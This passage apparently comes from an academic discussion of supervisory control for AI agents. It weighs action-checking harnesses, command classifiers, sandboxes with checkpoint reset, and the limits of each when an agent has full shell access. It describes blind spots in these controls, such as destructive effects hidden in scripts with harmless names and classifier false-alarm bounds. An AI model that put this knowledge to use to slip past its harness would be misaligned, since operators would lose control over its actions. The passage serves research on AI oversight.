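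Gu and Zhu accept that the full state of the real system is too large to list and only partly known. In their approach, the harness has to check only *consequential* actions, and the net has to record only the facts on which safety depends. For example, the net can represent an email by its category, without its text.

The reply does not work for a shell with full access to a live server, because somebody still has to decide which commands are consequential. AgentSpec can check for destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files, but a script with a harmless name can do the same damage. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database query beginning with SELECT may not be read-only, and do not claim to classify arbitrary code. In general, no algorithm can determine what an arbitrary program will do.

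The cautious solution is to treat every unknown command as possibly irreversible. In an automaton, "run command" would then lead to a state from which an uncontrollable result could reach any other state, including a forbidden one. Test (a) would delete the state after "run command", so the supervisor would forbid the shell altogether. The data-driven method would also forbid it, because the designer could not rule out the bad results.

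A classifier could let some commands through, but it would make mistakes. Ray shows that, for given information and a given rate of missed violations, the rate of false alarms cannot fall below a certain minimum, even if classifiers using the same information are combined. A gate that uses a classifier no longer guarantees that the agent can always finish.

The reply works better if the operator puts the shell in a sandbox without credentials or network access. *AgentRewind* mentions DeltaBox, which can restore a sandbox's files and running processes to an earlier checkpoint. The plant model can then represent all work in the sandbox as one state, with a controllable reset event that returns it to the checkpoint. Publishing, paying and sending messages require separate tools, which the harness checks. The model needs to list only these tools, their results and the reset.

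This solution makes the usual assumption that the agent cannot bypass the harness. It also requires that nobody else works in the sandbox, since a reset would erase their changes.

An agent that repairs live servers cannot do its job in a sandbox. Its operator could replace the shell with a few narrower tools, such as one that restarts a service and one that restores a backup, and list their possible results, but then the agent could not make repairs that nobody had foreseen. If the operator keeps the shell to allow such repairs, a supervisor cannot guarantee that a marked state stays reachable.
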